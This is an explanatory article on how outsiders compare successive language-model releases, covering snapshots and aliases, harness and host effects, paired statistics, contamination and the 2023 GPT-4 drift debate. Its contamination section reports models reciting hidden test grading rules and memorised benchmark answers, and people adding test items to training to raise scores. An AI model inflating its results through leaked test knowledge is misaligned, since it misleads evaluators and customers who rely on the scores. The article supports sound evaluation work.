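# Measuring the progress of language models across releases through public access

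## What outsiders can test and what they want to know

Large language models are computer programs that answer written prompts with text, code and other output. The companies that build them release new versions every few months. Outsiders such as academic researchers, journalists and business customers mostly judge progress through the same services everyone else uses, by giving the same tasks to an older and a newer model and comparing the answers. This method requires no inside information, but the company controls the product being tested and can change it.

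An outsider might want to know whether GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released on September 29, 2026, is better than GPT-5, the company's flagship model from August 2025, and by how much. Customers have a practical reason to ask, because OpenAI plans to shut GPT-5 down on December 11, 2026, and names GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement. OpenAI advises them to run representative requests against both models before they switch.

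The tester needs access to both models and has to pick the right pair for the question. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6.1 Sol costs less than GPT-6 Astra, which came out on September 3 as the company's most capable model. Customers can compare GPT-5 with Sol to learn what they gain by following OpenAI's advice. Measuring how far OpenAI's best public model has come in a year requires testing Astra.

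The tester then has to give both models the same tasks under comparable settings, and the settings are harder to match. Many current models reason before they answer, briefly or at length, and according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the thinking times of different models are not directly comparable because OpenAI tunes each model separately. Temperature, which controls how much chance affects word choice, used to be easier to match. But GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dropped the setting from the API version of October 21, 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*. So the tester has to decide what counts as a fair match, such as running both models at their defaults or both at their highest reasoning effort.

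Results on longer tasks also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model tasks, tools and memory and records its answers. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of language models, found that changing only the harness shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. For Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the difference was up to 15%. Anyone who tested GPT-5 in one harness and its successor in another could mistake a difference of that size for progress.

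Finally, the tester needs to judge both models by the same method, such as an answer key, a program that checks whether code runs, or a person with written criteria.

### Four routes to a model

Most people use language models through a chat application, where they pick a model from a menu, sometimes pick a level of thinking, and type. The company decides nearly everything else, including the hidden instructions that precede the conversation and, often, which model answers. ChatGPT has switched automatically between models since GPT-5. In March 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who had used up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking, although the smaller model did not appear in the menu. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined seven companies that run both a chatbot and an API and found that none disclosed which dated version of a model the chatbot was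 running. Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025 without indicating the change in its Gemini app (9to5Google, 2025). The application is the right place to test what ordinary users receive, but the tester can record little more than the label on the screen, the date and the conversation.

An API, the programming interface through which software sends prompts to a hosted model and receives answers, gives testers more control. They can choose the model, write the instructions, set the reasoning effort and automatically send the same thousand questions to two models. Small tests are cheap: OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol at $10 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), so a thousand answers of 10,000 tokens each would cost $100. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists what a tester should record for each run: the provider, the exact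 model identifier, the time, the interface, the instructions and prompt, any earlier conversation, the reasoning setting and the other generation settings, including which were left at their defaults.

Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also host models that others built, and can keep a model available after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September 10. However, the host can also affect test results. Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, varying only the host, and every model's score differed between hosts. Some hosts cut answers short and others rejected requests. In one case, a setting was lost between an intermediary and Bedrock, so OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored the same at all three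 levels of reasoning. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this test, which it does not normally do, so part of the spread reflects unreliable service rather than worse answers. A tester who uses a host has to record its name along with the model's.

Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it without the developer, and nobody can alter or withdraw the tester's copy. The tester can hold constant everything that the other routes leave to a provider, and should record the revision of the files, their numerical precision, the software that runs them and the template that formats the prompt. Epoch AI reports that even the way the software spreads a model over several chips has a small measurable effect. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) classed 94 of 139 releases by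 eleven developers in 2025 as open-weight and another 10 as fully open-source. But the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed, so testers cannot answer the question about GPT-5 and its successors with downloads alone. None of the four routes gives an ordinary tester access to models that a developer reserves for approved organizations, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Rosalind for biology.

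### Names, dates and defaults

A tester who uses an API has to know which version a model's name refers to. A snapshot is a model version that the provider offers as fixed, under its own identifier. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a different version at any time. An alias can look like a snapshot's identifier. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated version of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot with no date in its identifier, because Anthropic stopped including dates with the 4.6 generation.

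The difference between an alias and a dated snapshot matters once a test runs for more than a few weeks. OpenAI's alias chat-latest points to a model in use in ChatGPT at the time, and OpenAI updated the version behind it in June, August and October 2026. In *Feature Request*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked for a dated snapshot of GPT-5's fast chat model. The user wrote that the hidden instructions could stay secret and that researchers only needed a version whose behaviour would not change after they had published results about it.

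A provider deprecates a model by announcing that it will withdraw it, and retires the model when it stops offering it on a given service. Anthropic deprecated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 30, 2026, and set its retirement for November 30, so testers could still run it for two months. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. OpenAI, which calls retirement "shutdown", promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster schedule. A provider can retire a model from one service while keeping it on another. OpenAI withdrew o3 from ChatGPT on August 26, 2026, but kept it in the API, where its shutdown was set for December 11.

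Outsiders can also distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do when someone prompts and equips it well, from its default behaviour, which is what users get if they leave the settings alone. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT because users preferred faster answers, and on February 3 it shortened it a little more. It also cut the "extended" setting by mistake in January and restored it on February 4. Someone who tested the standard setting in December and again in February might have found the model weaker on hard problems. That result would have been accurate for the default setting but poor evidence that the model had lost any ability.

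Elicitation, the work of bringing out what a model can do, can make a large difference to test results. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported that the same model's score on tau-bench, a test in which a model deals with simulated customers, differed by 23 percentage points between MiniMax's own API and a standard interface. This self-reported difference is unusually large. Wu and colleagues found the same problem in users' reviews of writing style. Several people who praised a new model's prose had asked for short sentences or supplied a writing guide, so their praise reflected both the model and the prompt.

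### Three questions that sound alike

People who ask whether "the AI" has improved may want to know whether one named service has changed, whether a new release is better than its predecessor, or how fast the best public models are improving. An answer to one of these questions can mislead anyone who takes it as an answer to another.

Researchers use the term "drift" for changes in a service that keeps the same name. A tester can detect drift by repeating the same prompts on different dates, with a careful record of the earlier answers and enough repetitions to separate real change from the ordinary variation between answers. Testing whether a release beats its predecessor requires access to both snapshots, ideally on the same day.

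No single pair of releases can show how fast the best public models are improving. GPT-6.1 Sol could beat GPT-5 by a wide margin and still be no better than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. The lead can also pass from one company to another, so estimating the pace requires results from many developers over several years. It also requires linking, which means using shared models or tasks to place results from different tests or dates on one scale. Epoch AI collects results for this purpose, running some tests itself with consistent, documented settings and gathering other results from official leaderboards and original publications.

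A bug in GPT-6 Sol shows how easily these questions can be confused. OpenAI released the model on September 22, 2026, and three days later fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded its understanding of pictures. OpenAI recommended that customers who use images rerun their evaluations. If a tester had given the model a set of charts to read on September 23 and again on September 27, any rise in its score would have shown that the service had changed, but not that GPT-6 Sol reads charts better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. A tester who compared those two releases on September 23 would have underrated the newer one. The two runs would also have provided little evidence of how fast the field is advancing.

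### Why outsiders repeat what developers already measure

Developers published results on at least one benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, for 112 of the 139 releases that Baack and colleagues catalogued. Some developer-reported scores have held up well when outsiders checked them. Epoch AI compared developers' scores for top models on GPQA with its own runs and found no significant difference for any model. But this comparison could miss a modest exaggeration. In a separate trial on GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI got averages between 74% and 80% from one model with different prompts and temperatures, and the benchmark has so few questions that even this spread was not statistically significant.

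The stronger reason for outside testing is that even accurate scores can be useless for comparison if every company reports different ones. Baack and colleagues found 231 benchmarks in model announcements from 2025. Of these, 63.2% were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Some of this variation is expected, since the catalogue covers models that make images, audio and video as well as text. But developers also described the same benchmark as a measure of different abilities, depending on how they were presenting their models. An outside tester can give every company's model the same questions under one documented method. The tester can also choose tasks that no developer picked, and can keep them private so that no developer trains on them.

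Outsiders also test the service that the public gets. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not identify the dated snapshots that produced them. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets outsiders confirm that the model behind its API is the one in its published evaluation. Outsiders are not fully independent, however, because they rely on access that the company grants, often under terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so.

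### What can move during a comparison

A score can shift between runs because the system, the test or the judge has changed.

The system is the model plus whatever the provider puts around it. Wu and colleagues note that Xiaomi launched MiMo-V2.6-Pro on September 22, 2026, and on September 25 replaced it, under the same API name, with a version meant to repeat itself less. Results from September 24 and 26 therefore carry the same label but describe different systems.

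Tests also change, sometimes deliberately. The makers of some benchmarks add new questions over time so that developers cannot train on the answers, and evaluators must then rerun older models to keep the scores comparable. Other changes are accidental. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for its o3 and o4-mini models because of technical difficulties. Even an unchanged test can become easier for newer models if their training data includes its answers.

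Grading causes little trouble in a multiple-choice test, where a few lines of code can read the chosen letter. For open answers, evaluators often use another language model as the grader, and Epoch AI warns that the choice of grader can affect the score considerably. If testers access the grader through an alias, the provider can switch the underlying model without their knowledge. The provider can also retire the grader. Human graders may also come to expect more as models improve.

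Testers can avoid much of this trouble by rerunning the older model alongside the newer one, on the same day and with the same tasks and grader, because a change in the test or grader then usually affects both models. Leaked answers are an exception, since they tend to favour the newer model. This approach also requires that the older model still be available.

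## Giving successive models the same test

A tester who can still run both models has to choose tasks that neither developer used in training, run each task more than once, and compare the models' answers on each task as well as their average scores.

### Choosing the tasks

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways that test questions and their answers get into training data. When developers gather text from the web, they collect the benchmarks' own files, as well as blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. The smaller datasets that teach a model to follow instructions contain similar questions, and some people add test items on purpose to raise a score. The newer model's developer has had more time to pick up the questions in any of these ways.

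*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes how Schaeffer and Räuker ran two successive Moonshot AI releases, Kimi K3 and K3.1, on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands to a computer. The model is given the instructions but not the tests that decide whether its work passes. 23.3% of K3.1's attempts included statements of grading rules that exist only in the hidden tests, while none of K3's did. K3.1 also kept applying an old rule after the researchers edited the task to contradict it.

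*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the experiment with K3.1 Pro and K3, and found such rules on 9 of 63 tasks for the newer model and 1 of 63 for the older one. An automatic judge counted them, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but some individual cases are hard to explain away. One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, with no vocal ranges given. When the researchers asked K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden test checks. Some of the newer model's advantage on this benchmark may therefore come from memory of the tests.

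Leaks can also change which model comes first. In the same paper, researchers let four open-weight base models keep writing after answering a question. Base models have finished the first and largest stage of training but have not yet learned to behave as assistants. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, went on to write out other questions from the same test, with their answers. It reproduced 96.3% of the 164 programming problems in a benchmark called HumanEval, including the official solutions. When the researchers recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place to last. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. The recalculation is harsh, since a model might be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised, but it misses any leaked item that the model did not recite word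 for word.

Writing new tasks after both models have finished training reduces the risk of contamination, but *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) warns that a recent publication date alone does not make a test clean. For example, a new question may closely resemble an old one.

Testers can also alter familiar tasks and compare a model's scores on the two versions. MaxxBench does this by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 existing programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the originals and 62.5% of the altered versions, while Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% and 68.0%. The altered tasks may be harder, so the drops alone do not prove that either model had memorised anything. Kimi's lead over DeepSeek is more informative, and it shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5. Testers could use the same method to see how much of a new release's lead over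 its predecessor remains on altered tasks.

### Fixing the procedure and repeating the tasks

The tester should settle the prompts, the tools and the criteria for a correct answer before the first run, because choosing them after seeing some answers makes it easy to favour one model unintentionally. Each run's record should include the items Wu and colleagues list, above all the exact model identifier, the date and the reasoning setting.

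It also helps to compare a model with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with a "null test", which compares two sets of answers from the same model, where no true difference exists. If the procedure still shows a clear difference, it has a fault that the tester needs to find before comparing two releases.

An unchanged model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next because its output is partly random. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which is the variation in scores between equally good sets of questions. Repeating each task reduces prediction noise but not data noise, so even a hundred repeats of 20 tasks provide little evidence of how the models would do on other tasks.

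Collecting several answers to each task makes a model's average score more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the model's chance of solving a task is spread evenly from zero to one across the tasks. Collecting two answers per task instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, four answers cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. The tester has to average the answers to each task first and then treat each task as one observation, so four answers to each of 200 tasks count as 200 observations, not 800.

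Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers instead of repeating each question, even where the provider still allows it, because this changes the model's behaviour and can make the comparison less precise. A model might answer one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At temperature zero, it always gets the first right and the second wrong. Its answers no longer vary between runs, but its scores now differ more from question to question, and repeating the questions cannot average out those differences.

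### Comparing the models task by task

Suppose a tester runs an old model and a new one once each on the same 200 tasks. The old model solves 120 of them, or 60%, and the new one solves 132, or 66%.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 110 | 10 | 120 |
| Old model wrong | 22 | 58 | 80 |
| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

The new model is ahead by 6 points. To judge whether chance could explain that lead, the tester needs its standard error, which describes how much the difference would typically vary if someone repeated the whole exercise with similar tasks. If the two scores came from separate samples of tasks, the standard error would be

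√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 200) ≈ 0.048, or 4.8 points.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin, so the gain is 6 points, plus or minus about 9.4, and the old model could easily be the better one.

But both models attempted the same tasks, and this calculation ignores that. A paired comparison starts from the difference on each task, d, which is 1 if only the new model succeeds, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if they get the same result. With n tasks and an average difference d̄, the standard error that Miller gives is

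SE = √( Σ(d − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ).

Here the difference is 1 on 22 tasks, −1 on 10 and 0 on 168. The standard error is 2.8 points, and the gain is now 6 points, plus or minus about 5.5. The margin shrinks because much of the variation in each model's score comes from some tasks being harder than others, and mostly the same tasks are hard for both models. Taking the difference on each task removes that shared variation.

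The paired interval runs from about 0.5 to 11.5 points, which just excludes zero, but a stricter calculation makes the result less certain. McNemar's test uses only the 32 tasks on which the models differ. In the version used by *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), the tester subtracts 10 from 22, takes away 1, squares the result and divides by 32. That gives 3.78, slightly below the usual threshold of 3.84. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with Llama, uses an exact form of the test. For this example, the exact test calculates how often 32 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 22 to 10. The answer is 5.01% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. If the new model had gained one more task, both results would be significant. The new model is probably better on tasks of this kind, but the size of the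 improvement remains very uncertain.

The simpler interval can be unreliable on small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of tests with known true scores. With 100 questions and a single model, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They found the same kind of error in comparisons of two models and recommend other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

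Most real comparisons are also noisier than this example. Wang measured the noise in more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the variance of the paired difference on many benchmarks is close to p(1 − p) with one answer per question, where p is one model's accuracy. If that model scores 60%, the two models would disagree on nearly 50 of the 200 tasks, not 32. The margin would then be about 6.8 points, which is larger than the 6-point gain. Readers can use this rule when they have only the two published averages and no task-by-task results.

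A tester can work out in advance how many tasks a comparison needs. By Miller's formula, about 340 tasks give an 80% chance of detecting a true 6-point gain between models that disagree as often as the pair in the example. In one of Miller's own examples, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 tasks. Where new tasks are expensive, repeating the existing ones can partly make up for having too few. For a test of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, Miller calculates that collecting ten answers per question instead of one would lower the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Wang reports a larger effect for HumanEval, where a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant in an unpaired comparison. Pairing and averaging together reduce that to between 2 and 4 points.

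All these figures assume that the tasks are independent. Some tests ask several questions about one passage, or translate one question into many languages, and a model that misreads the passage may fail every question about it. When Miller corrected for this on DROP, a reading test, the standard error for Anthropic's models was about three times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small. A published margin of error is therefore better read as a minimum.

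### What counts as "the same settings"

Testers can mean two things when they say that two models had the same settings. Both models may have had an identical prompt, tools and harness, or each may have had the ones that suit it best, so that both had an equal chance to perform at their best.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how far apart one model's scores can be in two different harnesses. The test is a set of simple two-dimensional games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends partly on how many actions the model needs compared with human players. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, published two scores for Astra on September 3, 2026, the day the model came out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

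In the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks. These preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense the conversation when it becomes long. The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, but that explains almost none of the gap:

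| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Judging by the middle column alone, Astra needs a great deal of reasoning to play these games, although it oddly did worse with a little reasoning than with none. The right-hand column alone suggests that reasoning effort hardly matters. The better results also cost less at every effort level. At maximum effort, the run cost $26,098 in the Standard harness and $17,332 in the other.

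OpenAI had argued for its own settings before Astra came out, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes an experiment with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI trains its models to work this way, runs them this way in ChatGPT, and recommends that testers do the same.

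OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra leave little doubt that the effect is large. ARC Prize still defends the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and because ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Standard harness measures how models compare when they have to manage their own notes, while the Provider Adapter measures the results a customer can get by using the company's features. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result and labels them.

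Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate a model's progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW in its own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, while Astra's came from the other one. That comparison suggests a gain of 92 points, but the two models' Standard scores show a gain of 55. OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol can't complete the comparison on the other harness either, because it comes from the public games and Astra's 99.9% comes from a different set.

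"The same settings" can mean a shared prompt or the best prompt for each model, and either can bias the comparison. A shared prompt may favor the model it was written for, which is often the older one. Finding the best prompt for each model avoids this, but the result then depends on how hard the tester searched for each. The tester can try the same number of prompts on each model and choose among them using tasks that aren't in the test. Running both models under shared settings and again under tailored ones is safer still. Higher scores for the new release both times are stronger evidence of real improvement than higher scores only with its developer's harness.

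### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

A widely reported early comparison of two versions of the same model shows how much the results can depend on the choice of questions and the scoring rule. In July 2023, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through OpenAI's API. The models were given four kinds of task: deciding whether a number is prime, responding to 100 sensitive questions, writing code for 50 easy programming problems, and solving 467 visual puzzles. The design was sound in some respects. The researchers kept the prompts the same, used dated snapshots, and published their data and the models' responses.

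The prime-number result attracted the most attention. The researchers asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told them to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4's average reply shrank from 821 characters to about four, because the June version did not follow the instruction to reason and wrote only "No". Confino (2023) reported the drop in *Fortune* as 98% to 2%. To many users, the result seemed to confirm a suspicion that OpenAI had made the model worse.

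*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "composite" would have scored zero. Narayanan and Kapoor gave the same models 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called these numbers prime as well, and the June version almost always called them composite. They concluded that all four snapshots were equally bad at the task and that only the direction of their guesses had changed. In the March replies they examined, GPT-4 listed the possible divisors but did not carry out the divisions.

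In a later version of the paper, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers to the test, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June figure is about what a model would score by calling every number composite, which GPT-4 almost always did. The March figure is harder to reconcile with the critique. If the March version still recognised about 98% of the primes, it must have got about 70% of the composites right. The discrepancy probably arose because the two teams used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so at least half were even, while Narayanan and Kapoor had removed all numbers that were so easy to identify as composite.

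The later version also contains evidence that reasoning helped the March model answer correctly. On the prime-number task, the instruction to think step by step raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. The researchers added a second task, counting the numbers with a certain property in a short interval, where guessing yes or no doesn't help. The same instruction raised the March model's accuracy on this task from 27.0% to 83.6%. For the June model, the instruction made almost no difference on primes and added only about 3 points on the counting task. So the service had become much worse at these tasks for anyone who used that prompt.

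In the first version of the paper, the share of GPT-4's programs that LeetCode, a website with programming exercises, accepted as submitted fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. The prompt had asked for code only, but the June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the study had checked whether the code ran and not whether it was correct. This is slightly unfair, since LeetCode also tested what the programs did, but a correct program still failed if it had formatting marks around it. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the March version stayed at 52% and the June version rose to 70%. With only 50 problems, and treating the two scores as separate samples, the margin of error on that 18-point gain is about 19 points. The result undermines the claim that GPT-4 had become worse at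 programming, but it is weak evidence that the model had improved.

The study did show that GPT-4 had stopped following several instructions by June, which could break software that depended on the old behaviour. The change in behaviour was also larger than chance would produce. On a survey of opinions, GPT-3.5 changed its answers to 27% of the questions between March and June, while rerunning the March version changed only 2.8% of its answers and rerunning the June version changed 7.0%.

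The comparison of the March and June versions did not show that GPT-4 had lost a capability. Testing for a loss would have required looking for another prompt that made the June version reason in steps, then comparing its best results with the March version's. Narayanan and Kapoor did not run that test either. They argued from how companies build chatbots, saying that capabilities come mainly from the long, expensive first stage of training, which developers do not repeat for an update, while cheaper fine-tuning changes how a model responds. On that view, the June version probably still had the ability, and users needed slightly different prompts to bring it out. Narayanan and Kapoor also report Zaharia's confirmation that the researchers were not accusing OpenAI of deliberately degrading the model.

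### Answers that the newer model loses

An average can stay almost the same while many individual answers change. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's score on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers had changed by June. The June version corrected some earlier mistakes and made new ones.

In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) studied this pattern across successive releases of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama models. Each model read a search query and a passage, then graded the passage's relevance from 0 to 3. The researchers kept the prompts fixed and counted a grade as correct when it matched a human assessor's. They also counted regressions, which are query-passage pairs that the older model graded correctly and the newer one did not. The table shows some results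 for a prompt called UMBRELA, which asks the model for a grade directly. The accuracy columns cover two query collections, from 2019 and 2020.

| Update | Accuracy, 2019 | Accuracy, 2020 | Correct grades lost, per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3.7 to 3.8 | 45.0% to 46.7% | 51.6% to 51.2% | 2.3 |
| Gemini Flash Lite 3.1 to 3.5 | 46.8% to 54.1% | 58.8% to 62.0% | 5.7 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 23.0% to 35.9% | 23.8% to 40.7% | 6.7 |
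| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 60.3% to 38.7% | 28.0 |

Yu and colleagues describe the losses as shares of the older model's correct grades, but their accuracy figures rule this out. If GPT-5 Mini had lost 28% of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades, its accuracy on the 2019 collection could have fallen by at most 15.6 points, but it fell by 20.2. The losses are consistent with the accuracy figures if they are shares of all pairs, which would make them more serious. On that reading, Llama 3.1 misgraded more than a quarter of the pairs that Llama 3 had graded correctly, despite being far more accurate overall, and GPT-5 Mini misgraded nearly half of those that GPT-4o Mini had graded correctly.

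A business that depends on particular answers needs to know about these losses, which the average does not show. In the worked example above, the useful report is that the new model gained 22 tasks and lost 10, with a list of the 10 it lost.

However, the result of such a comparison also depends on the prompt. Yu and colleagues also used a method, EXAM, in which the model rates how well a passage answers a fixed list of questions, and these ratings determine the grade. Under EXAM, the move from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini raised accuracy on the 2019 collection from 39.0% to 45.1%. The UMBRELA result, which looks like a collapse, therefore cannot show that GPT-5 Mini is a worse judge of relevance in general.

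To find out why newer models got some grades wrong that older models had got right, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the old and new reasoning in thousands of these regressions among the Gemini Flash models. Under UMBRELA, it attributed 31.3% of them to the newer model focusing too narrowly on a single keyword or detail. Under EXAM, the most common cause was an overly strict threshold, and in 18.3% of cases the newer model gave a grade that contradicted its own sound reasoning. These labels are tentative because the model that assigned them belongs to the family under study and the researchers checked only 50 cases by hand.

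Some of the smaller losses may also be noise. Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini Flash models three times, and overall accuracy barely changed, but answers to individual pairs can still vary when the average is stable, as they did on the medical exam. To separate real losses from chance, a tester would have to repeat each pair several times and count a loss only where the older model usually succeeds and the newer one usually fails.

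## What stands behind a public model name

All these comparisons assume that a model's name refers to the same system throughout the test. A hosted model's name covers much more than the trained model, and the provider can change most of what it covers without changing the name.

### From the question to the answer

When a developer sends a question to a hosted model, the provider's software first looks up which model the name in the request refers to. Providers can point an alias to a different model, and they sometimes redirect names that look fixed. Since October 8, 2026, for example, Google has sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, as Facchini (2026) reports in *Auditing a Moving Target*. The software then routes the request to one of many machines. Abraham and Bucknall could not study this step because none of the providers in their sample reports the route in its responses.

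In a chat application, the provider also adds hidden instructions, called the system prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chatbot Grok on the social network X ran with improperly modified system prompts three times in 2025. The official explanations were rogue employees in two cases and a bad update in the third.

Safety filters, which are often programs separate from the model, can block the question or the answer. Microsoft's Azure service applies filters by default that OpenAI's API does not, so the same GPT-5 model may refuse a request on one service and answer it on the other. Facchini found that Anthropic returned Claude Fable 5 to service on July 1, 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. A test that counts refusals as wrong answers could give such a model a lower score even though the model is the same.

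The model uses its weights to compute a probability for each possible next token. Further training changes the weights. Quantization stores the weights with less numerical precision to save memory and money, which changes the probabilities slightly. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI states the precision at which it runs each model. Even with identical weights and precision, the probabilities can vary slightly between requests, because a machine processes several customers' requests together and the other requests affect the arithmetic.

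Finally, the provider decides how much computing the model may use for reasoning and what the default settings are. For example, OpenAI made changes to GPT-5.2's thinking time in early 2026.

A snapshot identifier fixes only some of these layers. Facchini read the documentation and contracts of five model providers and Together AI in October 2026, and found that four of the six offer names for fixed versions. Only Anthropic promises without qualification that the version will stay the same, and its promise does not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. OpenAI states that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can alter an unchanged model's output. None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will remain stable. Facchini was the only person to classify the passages, with help from a language model, but published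 the full list so that others can check it.

### What providers tell outsiders

For their Silent Updates Scorecard, Abraham and Bucknall used 29 questions to assess how much of this an outsider can follow from the public record of nine providers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The table shows some of the results.

| What the provider does | Providers, out of nine |
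|---|---|
| Offers model identifiers with a version or date | 9 |
| Keeps public release notes or a changelog | 8 |
| Publishes safety results with numbers | 7 |
| Documents an identifier that users can pin to one snapshot | 5 |
| Publishes a list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot that it evaluated for safety | 1, in part |
| Lets an outsider confirm that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 |

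Anthropic is the partial success. Its safety report on Claude Opus 4.7 says that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, but some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Providers are also better at announcing new models than at describing changes to existing ones. Only three or four of the nine providers document such changes (the paper gives both numbers).

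One person scored all the providers using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score, but did not score the providers independently. The totals, which range from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI out of 37, depend on how the researchers defined and weighted the questions. Simple counts, such as how many providers keep a changelog, are more reliable. A low score means only that outsiders cannot check something, and is not evidence that the provider has done anything wrong.

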